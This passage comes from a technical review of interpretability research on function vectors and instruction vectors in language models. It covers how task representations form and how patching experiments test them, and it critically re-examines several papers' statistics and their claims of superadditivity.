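*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts a function vector from each prompt instead of averaging over many. It also extracts one for each example in the prompt, by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. In Gemma-2-2b, a weighted sum of the vectors for the examples closely matches the vector for the whole prompt, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.925 on average. Inserting this sum into a bare query recovers most of the accuracy. This fits the conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

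The attention weights depend on what else is in the prompt. Some examples fit more than one rule, because changing a word's letters and copying the word can give the same result. When a prompt mixes such examples with unambiguous ones, the heads attend more to the unambiguous ones. This effect is stronger when the examples can exchange information in earlier layers. The model thus reroutes attention while it builds the task representation, but this doesn't show whether the finished representation reroutes anything afterwards.

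The choice of heads is also partly arbitrary. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* selects heads whose output on a task differs most from what their average behaviour predicts. It inserts only those differences, which transfer about as well as vectors from heads chosen by causal effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranks heads by how consistently they represent a concept across prompt formats. Almost none of its top 20 heads are also in the top 20 by causal effect, which measures how well a head restores the answer.

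A sum can also hide opposing contributions. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) finds that some candidate heads support the right answer and others systematically suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two families of rules. The same head can suppress the right answer in one task and support it in another.

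Two vectors can produce similar behaviour through different edits to the residual stream. In the state-tracking model from the previous section, Shih and colleagues produced the intended next state in 80% of cases by editing the stored state directly, and in 64.3% with a function vector. But at most 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the residual stream that the direct edit changed.

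### Instruction vectors and forgetting

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues studied why models lose abilities when developers fine-tune them on new tasks. They use the term "instruction vector" in a different sense from Bigoulaeva and colleagues. Each of Jiang and colleagues' vectors is the sum of ten heads' average outputs on prompts with ten worked examples, all of which include the instruction, so it is a function vector.

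Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 7B on six tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell to 3% without examples and 15% with ten. Adding the vector for that test raised accuracy to 49% if the vector came from the original model, and to 47% if it came from the fine-tuned model itself, so the fine-tuned model could still form a usable task vector from examples. They infer that fine-tuning had mostly suppressed the old computation by adding new patterns on top of it, rather than erasing it.

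The result is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that the old circuit did. Guessing among five options would give 20% accuracy, so a model at 3% had probably stopped giving valid options. The vector may have restored only the answer format, while the fine-tuned model produced the answer with whatever computation it now had.

A follow-up extended the work to four models and called the vectors "function vectors". In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), subtracting the vector of the most recently learned task also helped, in one case raising the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, from 39.5 to 49.1. This suggests that the new task's representation had been interfering with the old one, but it also does not show which components each representation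 uses.

### Sufficiency and the route taken

The experiments with bare queries are strong evidence that a vector can be sufficient to produce a behaviour, because a query like "tall:" doesn't specify a task. They don't show that the model depends on the same information when it solves the task normally.

The changed answers also don't show which route the computation takes through the model. As in Gibson and colleagues' small network, the vector could have selected a different circuit, or a shared circuit could have produced the new answers. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to insert the vector and also ablate later components.

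Nearly all the vectors in these experiments also come from worked examples. Researchers can extract function vectors from written instructions too, and those may differ from the ones that examples produce for the same task.

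## Whether different statements of a task produce the same vector

A written instruction and a list of examples can specify the same task with hardly a word in common. "Map a country to its capital city" and "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago" both make "Cairo" the right answer for "Egypt". If one compact state selects the circuit for this task, both prompts should produce it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from both instructions and examples.

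### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues followed the extraction procedure of Todd and colleagues, but replaced the examples with an instruction. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote about 200 short and 200 longer instructions for each task, such as "Create an opposing term" for antonyms. For each model and task, the researchers kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy and averaged every head's output over 100 prompts containing them.

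To rank the heads by causal effect, they also needed prompts that give no information about the task, and an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues used three replacements, each of about the same length as the real instruction and about as probable according to the model:

- meaningless strings of tokens, such as "cabbage(path_info ===";
- fragments of Wikipedia text, such as "Based in Toledo";
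- instructions for other tasks, such as "Provide the plural version".

An instruction for another task is still a request, so heads that score well against it probably carry information about which task it is. With Wikipedia text as the replacement, a high-scoring head might only indicate that the prompt contains a request. In practice, the three replacements produced similar rankings, and the researchers averaged them.

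They ran the procedure on 50 tasks and 12 models, eight from the Llama family and four from OLMo-2. Adding the resulting vectors to bare queries raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves work much better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, averages 85% with the five best instructions and 8% with none. The vectors also did poorly in prompts with shuffled examples, where function vectors extracted from examples are highly effective.

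### Which heads the two kinds of vector share

Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 top heads for instructions with the 20 top heads for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in each of the two Llama-3.2-3B models (a Jaccard overlap of 0.21) and four in each of the two Llama-3.1-8B models (0.11). Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but greater than expected by chance. Changing the length of the instructions or the type of replacement made little difference to the top heads, which suggests that the difference between the heads for instructions and those for examples is more than noise from the choice of prompts.

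Some of the gap could still come from how the heads are scored. A head's score for examples measures how well it restores the model's performance on a prompt with wrong answers, while its score for instructions measures how well it does so on a prompt with irrelevant text. A head could score well on one and not the other even if it carries the same task information for examples and instructions.

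Across the 12 models, the average effect of the top 20 heads was also 2.1 to 4.8 times as large for examples as for instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that the model spreads the task information from an instruction over more heads. This makes the representation less compact, at least in the attention heads at the last token. This spread may also reduce the measured overlap, because small differences decide which heads reach the top 20 when many have similar scores.

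### Mixing heads from one source with outputs from the other

Davidson and colleagues also separated the choice of heads from the choice of prompts used to record their outputs. They summed the average outputs of the top instruction heads on example prompts, and those of the top example heads on instruction prompts. If the model used the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, the two resulting vectors should work about equally well.

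Every vector that mixed heads from one kind of prompt with outputs from the other did worse than the matched vectors. In most comparisons, accuracy fell less with instruction heads and example outputs than with example heads and instruction outputs. The researchers conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. As a control, they built vectors from the heads with the smallest effects, and these did no better than adding no vector.

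This asymmetry is difficult to interpret because the two mixtures differ in both their heads and their outputs. Outputs recorded on examples may simply make stronger vectors, whichever heads they come from. The causal scores of the heads don't settle the matter either. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a head from each set raised the probability of the right answer by the following amounts on average:

| | On example prompts | On instruction prompts |
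|---|---|---|
| Top heads for examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Top heads for instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Davidson and colleagues point out that the instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts (0.0037) than the example heads have on instruction prompts (0.0019). They argue that this can't be because heads generally have larger effects on example prompts, since the median head has a larger effect on instruction prompts. But the comparison is between top heads, which do have larger effects on example prompts. As a share of the effect achieved by the best heads for each kind of prompt, the instruction heads reach 25% on examples and the example heads reach 28% on instructions. In the other three models with published scores, the figures are 16–23% and 33–50%, so by this measure the asymmetry is reversed. The scores do support the more basic finding that the two sets of heads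 are partly specialised, because each achieves at most half of the attainable effect on the other kind of prompt.

### Adding both vectors, or one vector twice

If the vectors from instructions and examples contain different information, adding both should work better than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues found that it did in nearly every case. The main exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They added the vectors at a fixed layer, a third of the way through the network, which worked poorly for that model. They take the improvement as evidence that the two vectors are complementary.

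Their own control weakens this conclusion. Adding two vectors usually changes the residual stream more than adding one, and the size of the change alone could explain the benefit. When they added the same vector twice, some models did about as well as with the two different vectors, and occasionally better, so the improvement in those models isn't evidence of complementary information. The advantage of using both vectors was clearer when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, and when they tested each vector on the kind of prompt it hadn't come from. Some complementarity is therefore still plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A stricter control would scale each single vector to the length of the sum.

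### What post-training changes

Developers produce a base model by training a language model to predict text. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Function vectors from instructions work better after post-training, while those from examples already work well in base models.

OLMo-2's developers released the model after each stage of training, which lets researchers compare the stages. Instruction-based function vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, and again after preference optimisation, in which it learns from comparisons between responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed their effectiveness little.

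With the five best instructions for each task, the base OLMo-2 model averages 82% accuracy and the final model 84%, so the difference between them probably isn't due to the base model being bad at following instructions. Post-training seems instead to have changed where or how the model represents these tasks. Before post-training, the heads in the Llama models that only instructions use were on average several layers later than the heads for examples. Afterwards, they were at almost the same depth. The number of heads that instructions and examples share stayed the same.

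Davidson and colleagues also took instruction-based function vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the vectors achieve in the post-trained versions. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. The later layers of the first three models can evidently use such a vector before any post-training. If the vector does select a circuit, that circuit probably already existed, and post-training improved the signal for it that the earlier layers produce from an instruction.

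### The same task in different formats

Examples can also present one task in different ways. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, across three formats: English examples with free answers, the same in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the tasks differ. But free-answer and multiple-choice prompts for the same task produce nearly orthogonal vectors. An antonym vector from free-answer prompts is therefore much closer to a plural vector from free-answer prompts than to an antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts. The pattern also holds when the multiple-choice prompts require a word instead of a letter, so the type of output doesn't explain it.

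This looks like strong evidence against a common vector, but a simple calculation shows that it isn't. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part f and a task part t, and that all the different parts are orthogonal. If the whole vector has length 1, then

|f|² + |t|² = 1

Two vectors with the same format and different tasks have a cosine similarity of |f|², which would have to be 0.90 to match the result, leaving 0.10 for |t|². Two vectors with the same task and different formats have a cosine similarity of |t|², so they would be nearly orthogonal even though their task parts are identical. The real vectors may not have this structure, but the similarity scores don't rule it out. Subtracting the average vector for each format before comparing them would be more informative.

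Nadaf gives another reason not to rely on cosine similarity. Across the eight templates for each task, the similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer beyond what the task explained. How well a vector worked on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

Interventions are better evidence. *Causality ≠ Invariance* used ambiguous prompts, with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. Given the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French examples promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The French vector therefore conveyed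 both the relation and the language, while the multiple-choice vector mostly conveyed the format.

But task information can also cross formats. When the researchers copied the average output of single heads from multiple-choice prompts into English free-answer prompts with corrupted examples, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was 0.02. Most of the heads they found by cross-format patching also supply the ordinary function vectors. The researchers suggest that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" and should be written as a function of both task and format.

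*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an even stronger dependence on the form of the output. A representation for writing a word in capitals didn't transfer at all to a task that also required a full stop, and one for giving a letter count as "5" didn't transfer to giving it as "five". Between tasks with similar output structures, representations transferred about 90% of the time. One possible reason is that a representation carries the operation and the format together. If a model wrote "5" where the test required "five", an exact-match score would count a successful transfer of the operation as a failure.

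### Representations that formats do share

*Causality ≠ Invariance* ranks heads by how consistent their outputs are across formats. It compares each head's outputs on all pairs of 1,050 prompts and measures whether pairs with the same relation are more similar. Summing the outputs of the highest-ranked heads gives "concept vectors". On the query "salty", these raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points in all three formats. In Spanish prompts, concept vectors extracted from English examples promoted the Spanish antonym, which suggests that they represent the relation but not the language.

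A concept vector has little effect on a bare query. It works only when the prompt already contains the relation, as the ambiguous prompts do. If it could also start a task, it would be an ideal selector. The researchers propose that the concept-vector heads may detect the relation while the function-vector heads trigger its execution, or that the concept-vector heads may belong to a backup circuit. Their method selected only heads that represent all seven relations consistently, so it could miss heads dedicated to one.

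Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for "lexical task heads" by passing each head's output through the model's output layer. A head counted if, on at least 10% of a task's prompts, the top ten tokens included a word that describes the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "city" for capitals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average across 17 tasks. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues found only four shared heads among the top 20. The results are compatible because Yang, Li and colleagues selected heads by the words their outputs resemble, while Davidson and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer.

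Shared words don't prove that the heads share a function, so Yang and colleagues also patched the heads. They recorded the heads' average outputs on prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is" and "Korea: Seoul; Japan:", then inserted them at various strengths into the bare prompt "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect. This is the best evidence here for a task signal that doesn't depend on how the prompt states the task. However, the heads recover as little as 10% of performance on some tasks and up to 90% on others, and Yang and colleagues describe them as only part of the mechanism.

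The shared heads also explain some of the differences in accuracy between prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms can vary by a factor of four depending on the prompt. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly. Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones corrected some of the failures. At least for these heads, then, rewording a prompt can change the strength of the signal without replacing it with a different one.

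### When a usable representation appears

Even within one prompt, the model may not keep the same task representation throughout. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tracked the representation token by token in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts consist of examples in the form "Q: true A: false", followed by a new question. At each formatting token, such as "Q", "A" and the colons, they tested whether a simple classifier could identify the task from the residual stream state, and whether copying that state to the same token in a query with no examples would make the model perform the task.

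After one complete example, the classifier could almost perfectly identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from any of the formatting tokens. It also did well on nine list tasks that shared the same vocabulary, so it wasn't just recognising the kinds of words in the prompt. But in most tasks, the copied states restored almost no accuracy unless they came from the colon immediately before the answer. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the examples, but a state that can reinstate the task by itself usually forms only when the model is about to answer. Li and colleagues call this a "just-in-time" representation.

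The separation isn't complete, since a classifier trained on the other formatting tokens could also identify the task at the final colon, perfectly for most tasks and in about 75% of cases for list operations. Copying the state at the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored performance on some tasks. A copied state can also fail because it is in the wrong place for later heads to use, so a failure doesn't show that the state lacks usable task information.

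Copying the state before the answer restored more accuracy when the prompt included more examples. For 12 of the 14 tasks, the restored accuracy grew roughly in step with the accuracy of the full prompt. In the two exceptions, the model had to count the colours or fruits in a list. With 32 examples, the copied state recovered less than half of the full prompt's accuracy on these two tasks, which suggests that these tasks need information from several tokens or layers.

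A single state may also cover only part of a task. One of Li and colleagues' prompts requires three successive operations, turning "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes". In such tasks, the state at the colon usually enabled only the first answer. Copying the states at the later commas restored the next answer in 20–46% of cases, depending on the model, while inserting the colon's state there instead restored it in less than 1%. The model apparently forms a new representation as it reaches each operation. Function vectors showed the same pattern in Qwen3 models.

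When information about the task is spread over several tokens, tests of a single position can also miss how much the model depends on it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* found that corrupting the state at any one example had no effect on the answer, but copying the states at every example's answer together transferred the task in 96% of cases.

### One selector or one for each presentation

The evidence suggests that each way of presenting a task produces its own function vector, and that these vectors share some task information. Instructions and examples draw on mostly different heads, and a change of format can alter what a vector makes the model do. But the French vector still produced antonyms, and outputs from instructions and examples were interchangeable in Yang and colleagues' shared heads. Both results would be surprising if the representations were completely independent.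 Nobody has isolated the common part in a form that can start the task from a bare query in every format. Function vectors can start the task, but they also encode the format. Concept vectors are almost consistent enough across formats, but they lack this effect.

Davidson and colleagues caution that failing to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists. They examined only the outputs of attention heads at the last token, and they used only one method to choose the heads. A common state could form earlier, at the end of the instruction, or lie along a direction to which many heads each contribute slightly. Li and colleagues copied one token's state at one layer, so their results have a similar limit.

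Separate vectors could still select the same circuit if later components respond to them in the same way. Yang and colleagues report some evidence for this. The heads that retrieve the answer, such as "Tokyo" for "Japan", also overlap between prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. Strengthening the lexical task heads makes more of these retrieval heads produce the right answer.

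## Patching the end of an instruction

Davidson and colleagues examined only the last token of the prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) used patching to look for a task representation earlier in the prompt, at the end of the instruction. Their evidence that this representation selects a circuit comes from a separate method, which traces paths through the model.

### Models, tasks and the patch

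The experiments used OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, which have 16 and 32 layers, numbered from 0. For each size, the researchers compared the base model with versions released after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). OLMo-2's developers trained the DPO version from the SFT version, so the comparison shows what DPO adds to SFT, although the researchers describe the two versions as independent of each other.

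Four of the tasks form two pairs with identical queries. One pair is the comparative and antonym tasks, and the other asks for an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. ChatGPT-5-nano generated about 200 samples for each task, and the researchers checked them by hand. They added four tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models: interpreting metaphors, deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no, counting objects and spotting sarcasm. Most models gave an answer of the right type, such as a colour, more than half the time on most tasks.

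The researchers copied the residual stream at the instruction's last token, a full stop, onto the filler token that replaces the instruction. They did this after one or more layers, always copying to the layer the residual stream came from, and compared the result with an unpatched run on the filler and the query.

The saved state can't contain anything about the query, because the model computes each token's state only from that token and the ones before it. In the patched run, the model can't read the words of the instruction, so any task information it gains must come from the inserted state.

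Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the change in the answer's logit and in its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the model's top choice, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. They relied mainly on reciprocal rank because an inserted state with a large norm could raise the logits of all tokens.

### The effect of one layer and of two

They patched each layer alone and every pair of layers. This table shows the average gain in reciprocal rank for the best single layer, followed by that for the best pair. The appendix lists only the ten strongest combinations for each task and model, so "≤" marks an upper limit for single layers that are not among them.

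| Task | 1B base | 1B SFT | 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.14 | ≤0.06 → 0.08 |
| Comparative | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
| Animal's colour | 0.11 → 0.15 | ≤0.08 → 0.11 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Whether it can fly | ≤0.05 → 0.17 | ≤0.02 → 0.05 | 0.02 → 0.06 |

Patching a second layer helped with some of the animal tasks and made little difference to the adjective tasks. All the gains are small. A gain of 0.14 is about what would result if the patch moved the answer from a very low rank to the top on 14% of prompts and did nothing on the rest. The inserted states carry task information, but not nearly enough to replace the instruction.

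In the 1B SFT model, the best combination for each of the four BigBench tasks had a gain of 0.00. In the 7B SFT model, the best gains ranged from 0.00 for counting to 0.14 for sarcasm.

The most effective layers were mostly in the first half of the network, sometimes together with a late one, but which layers were best depended on the measure. For comparatives in the 1B SFT model, layer 0 raised reciprocal rank the most, while layers 5 and 11 together raised the logit the most. In the 7B SFT model, the best pair raised the reciprocal rank of the correct comparative by 0.13, although every combination lowered its logit by at least 1.75. The comparative must have moved up because the logits of competing words fell even further. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found similar discrepancies between measures when they used patching to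 locate other behaviours.

The choice of baseline also matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching tests for whatever differs between the two runs. The filler run has no instruction, so the inserted state could help by indicating that the prompt asks for a one-word answer, without specifying which one. A stricter test would use the task pairs. Researchers could insert the antonym state into a prompt with the comparative instruction and measure the difference between the logits of "short" and "taller". This design follows Zhang and Nanda's recommendations to replace key words with similar ones and measure a logit difference.

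The experiment also took states only from the last token of the instruction, so it can show which layers matter there, but not whether states from other tokens in the instruction would work worse.

### What a second layer adds at the same position

Inserting a second state at the same token can add information that the first lacks. In the original run, attention heads at the full stop can copy information from the instruction's words at every layer. The filler token has no instruction before it. After a patch at layer 3, the residual stream carries the inserted state forward and later layers can process it, but they can't add the information that heads at the full stop would have copied after layer 3.

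A patch at layer 14 supplies a more complete state, but in the layers up to 14, the query's tokens have already attended to a filler that contains no information about the task. Patching both layers gives the early state to layers 4 to 14 and the late state to layer 15. This helps if the model uses task information at several depths and each depth requires a different version of it.

If this explanation is right, a state inserted after layer 15, the last layer of the 1B model, should have no effect, because no other token can read it. On antonyms, patching layers 3 and 15 together indeed raises the reciprocal rank by 0.14, the same gain as patching layer 3 alone.

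Adding a third layer helped on some tasks. In the 1B SFT model, the best gain for colours rose from 0.11 with two layers to 0.18 with three, but the best gain for antonyms stayed at 0.14. In the 1B base model, the best gain for flying rose from 0.17 to 0.22.

These results complicate the claim that the representation is compact. It still occupies a single token and only two or three of the model's 16 layers, but a researcher who checked one layer at a time could conclude that a task such as flying had almost no representation at that token. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* cites a similar finding for prompts with examples, where combining states from several layers and tokens produced better task vectors. However, the states at different layers are successive versions of one running sum rather than separate stores, so the model may need several snapshots of a single representation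 as it develops.

### The test for superadditivity

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that the layers do more together than separately. They call instruction vectors superadditive, meaning that

f(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ) ≥ f(xᵢ) + f(xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the states inserted at two layers and f is the effect of the patch. They infer that the two states interact nonlinearly, and that methods which test one component at a time can therefore miss important ones.

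The warning about testing components separately is sound even without this result, as Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit shows. But the average gains support superadditivity only for some pairs of layers:

| Model and task | Layers | Gain from each alone | Gain together | Prompts that satisfy the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, flying | 4 and 8 | ≤0.05 and ≤0.05 | 0.17 | 57% |
| 7B SFT, flying | 0 and 13 | 0.02 and ≤0.01 | 0.06 | 58% |
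| 1B base, colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.14 | 44% |
| 7B DPO, comparative | 8 and 9 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 66% |
| 1B DPO, antonym | 0 and 3 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.07 | 67% |

In the two flying examples, the joint gain from patching both layers is, on average, clearly larger than the sum of the gains from patching each layer alone. In the other three examples, the joint gain is smaller than that sum, and for antonyms it is smaller than the gain from either layer alone.

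The percentages in the last column follow from the paper's t-tests. For each of the ten strongest combinations, the researchers gave a prompt a score of 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, then tested the scores statistically. They report t-values from about −985 to −4,999, some infinite ones, and p-values below 10⁻¹⁹⁸. The finite t-values fit the formula

t = (s − 50) / √(s(1 − s)/99)

where s is the share of 100 prompts that satisfy the inequality. If s is 0.99, for example, t is −4,901, a value that appears repeatedly in the results. The test seems to have compared a share between 0 and 1 with 50, when it should have compared it with 0.5. Any data would look extremely significant under this test, so the p-values provide no support for superadditivity.

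Solving the formula for s gives the share of prompts. For layers 4 and 8 in the flying task, it is 57 out of 100, which is not clearly more than half. The share can also be high when the average effect isn't superadditive, as in the last two rows of the table. One likely reason is that the inequality allows equality, so it holds for any prompt where neither patch changes anything.

The tests also include single layers, for which the inequality becomes f(x) ≥ 2f(x). This is true only if the patch has no effect or does harm. The share is 60% for layer 3 in the 1B SFT model, the best single layer for antonyms. If the researchers applied the same inequality there, the patch failed to help on most prompts.

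### How reciprocal rank can create superadditivity

Even a clear excess in reciprocal rank wouldn't show that two layers interact. Suppose "short" starts at rank 100 and each of two patches raises its logit by 1. Either patch alone moves it past 50 competitors to rank 50. Both together raise its logit by 2, which moves it past another 48 to rank 2.

| | Logit gain | Rank | Reciprocal rank | Gain in reciprocal rank |
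|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | – |
| Either patch alone | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both patches | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The joint gain of 0.49 is far larger than the sum of the single gains, 0.02, even though the logits add, because reciprocal rank barely changes while an answer is far down the list and changes a great deal near the top. Reciprocal rank can also hide cooperation between patches, since if each patch alone lifts an answer from second place to first, both together can't lift it any higher.

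This could explain the flying results, where the single gains were tiny and the joint gain was larger. The appendix gives only averages, so we can't tell how often this happened on individual prompts.

### Whether the logit results avoid the problem

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report logits, which avoid the distortion from ranks. In at least one case, patching two layers together seems to have a larger effect than the sum of patching each alone. For animal colours in the 1B base model, patching layer 6 alone raises the answer's logit by 0.55 and patching layer 14 alone raises it by at most 0.37, but patching both raises it by 1.15.

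Other pairs are clearly not superadditive. For flying in the 7B DPO model, layers 0 and 1 raise the logit by 4.05 and 3.44 separately and by 4.41 together. Excluding pairs that involve the last layer, the published BigBench results give the joint effect and both single-layer effects for 20 pairs. The joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single-layer effects in 14 of them and exceeds it by at most 0.07 in the other six. The sample is biased because it lacks pairs of individually weak layers, where superadditivity would be easiest to see.

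Some pairs of layers satisfy the inequality without helping. For antonyms in the 7B base model, patching layer 5 lowers the right answer's logit by 6.54, patching layer 7 lowers it by 6.58, and patching both lowers it by 6.51. The inequality holds because −6.51 is greater than −13.12, the sum of the separate effects, but this means only that the second patch does no further damage.

The logit results for the adjective and animal tasks also contain an unexplained discrepancy. For antonyms in the 1B SFT model, patching layers 3 and 15 together raises the logit by 1.73, whereas patching layer 3 alone raises it by at most 0.94. The layer 15 state is inserted after the last layer, so it shouldn't be able to affect the answer, and in the BigBench logit results it doesn't. The two experiments probably differed in some detail of the patch or the baseline. Until someone resolves this, the excess for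 animal colours is weak evidence of an interaction.

A raw logit also doesn't show whether the patch favoured the right answer over others. A patch that raised every token's logit by 1 would leave the model's choice unchanged. Measuring the difference between the logits of the two answers in a task pair would avoid this problem.

But even a superadditive logit difference wouldn't prove a nonlinear interaction, because the late patch overwrites the state that the early patch left at the filler. Suppose the early state raises the logit by 1 through the layers that read it before the late patch, but lowers it by 0.5 through the layers after that, where it is out of date. Suppose the late state raises the logit by 1. Separately, the patches raise the logit by 0.5 and 1. Together, they raise it by 2, because the late state replaces the early one before the later layers read it. The joint effect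 exceeds the sum of 1.5, even though the layers' contributions only add.

If the early state is still useful to the later layers, the same overwriting makes the joint effect smaller than the sum. This may be why layers 0 and 3 do worse together than separately on antonyms. Researchers could separate overwriting from interaction by using path patching to let each inserted state reach only a fixed set of later layers. Any remaining difference between the joint logit effect and the sum would be much better evidence of an interaction.

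Some nonlinear interaction is likely, since attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear. Patching neighbouring layers together also has a precedent in a study of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers at once, and this identified the important region more sharply than patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. It is still unclear how large the interaction between instruction states is and whether the model relies on it.

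### Two hundred ways to word each instruction

The patching experiments used one wording for each task. To see whether the state at the end of an instruction depends on its wording, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had ChatGPT-5-nano write 200 rephrasings of each of the four adjective and animal instructions, and checked them by hand. They then recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last token of each rephrasing.

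In a two-dimensional projection, the states formed a cluster for each task, but some clusters overlapped, including those for comparatives and antonyms. The researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that separates groups with flat boundaries, on the full-dimensional states from some of the instructions. The probe identified the task of the remaining instructions with more than 98% accuracy. This held for both base and post-trained models, so the tasks are distinguishable even without post-training.

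The probe shows that the task can be decoded despite changes in wording, at least among instructions from one source. But, like the classifier that Li and colleagues trained, it doesn't show that the model uses this information. Rephrasings of the antonym instruction are likely to contain words such as "opposite", and the state at the full stop could retain traces of those words without representing the task in a form the model can use.

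Researchers could test this directly by patching in the state from each of the 200 rephrasings and comparing the effects. If "give the opposite" and "state the antonym" produce interchangeable states, inserting either state should make "short" more likely by about the same amount. Researchers could also average the states from half the rephrasings and insert the result in place of a state from the other half. Averaging should remove much of what is specific to one wording, as it does for function vectors.

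### Before the query or just before the answer

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that models represent instructions before processing the query. For prompts with examples, Li and colleagues reach the apparently opposite conclusion that a state capable of reinstating the task usually forms only just before the answer.

The full stop comes before the query, so the model's state there can't depend on the query. If inserting that state transfers any task information, the model must have formed that information eagerly, before reading the query. But the model may still need to convert it into another form before it can answer.

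The two studies also set very different standards for success. Li and colleagues counted only exact answers, while the other study measured the reciprocal rank of the right answer. Many of the patches in the OLMo-2 models raised reciprocal rank by about 0.08, which is the gain from moving the right answer from rank 50 to rank 10. Li and colleagues would have counted such a patch as a failure, because the model's top answer would still be wrong. Some of the states that they found ineffective might have produced similar gains in rank.

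They also patched one layer at a time. They acknowledge that overwriting a middle layer may discard task information from earlier layers, and that restoring several layers could reveal a different timing. On the flying task, for example, patching pairs of layers in the 1B base model had a much larger effect than patching any single layer.

The two findings are compatible if the end of the instruction stores information that the model later uses at the last token to build an active task representation. Li and colleagues partly succeeded in copying states from before the query to the colon before the answer, which fits this account. Researchers could test it by inserting the end-of-instruction states at the filler and recording the outputs of the heads that write function vectors at the last token. If those heads produce their usual outputs for the task, the state at the full stop is probably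 one of their sources.

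## Tracing paths from the instruction to the answer

The patching results suggest that the end of an instruction holds some information about the task, but they don't show how the later layers use it. To study that, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths through the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, from individual tokens of the prompt to the answer. They based their description of instruction vectors as "circuit selectors" on this experiment. They developed a new method for tracing the paths because they believe superadditivity makes testing one component at a time misleading.

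### Turning nonlinear steps into linear ones

In a fully linear network, the output would be a sum of contributions, one for each route a token's content can take to the output. MLP blocks and normalisation prevent this, because their effect on one part of the input depends on the rest of it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore run the model on a single prompt and replace each of these steps with a linear map that gives the same result on that prompt.

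An MLP block with ReLU computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). If two of its neurons have sums of 2 and −1, ReLU turns them into 2 and 0, which is the same as multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 0. A diagonal matrix D can hold these ones and zeros for all the neurons, so that

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) = W₂DW₁x = Vx

Once D is fixed, the whole block is a single matrix V. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. If that measure is 5 on this prompt, the method multiplies by a fixed 1/5.

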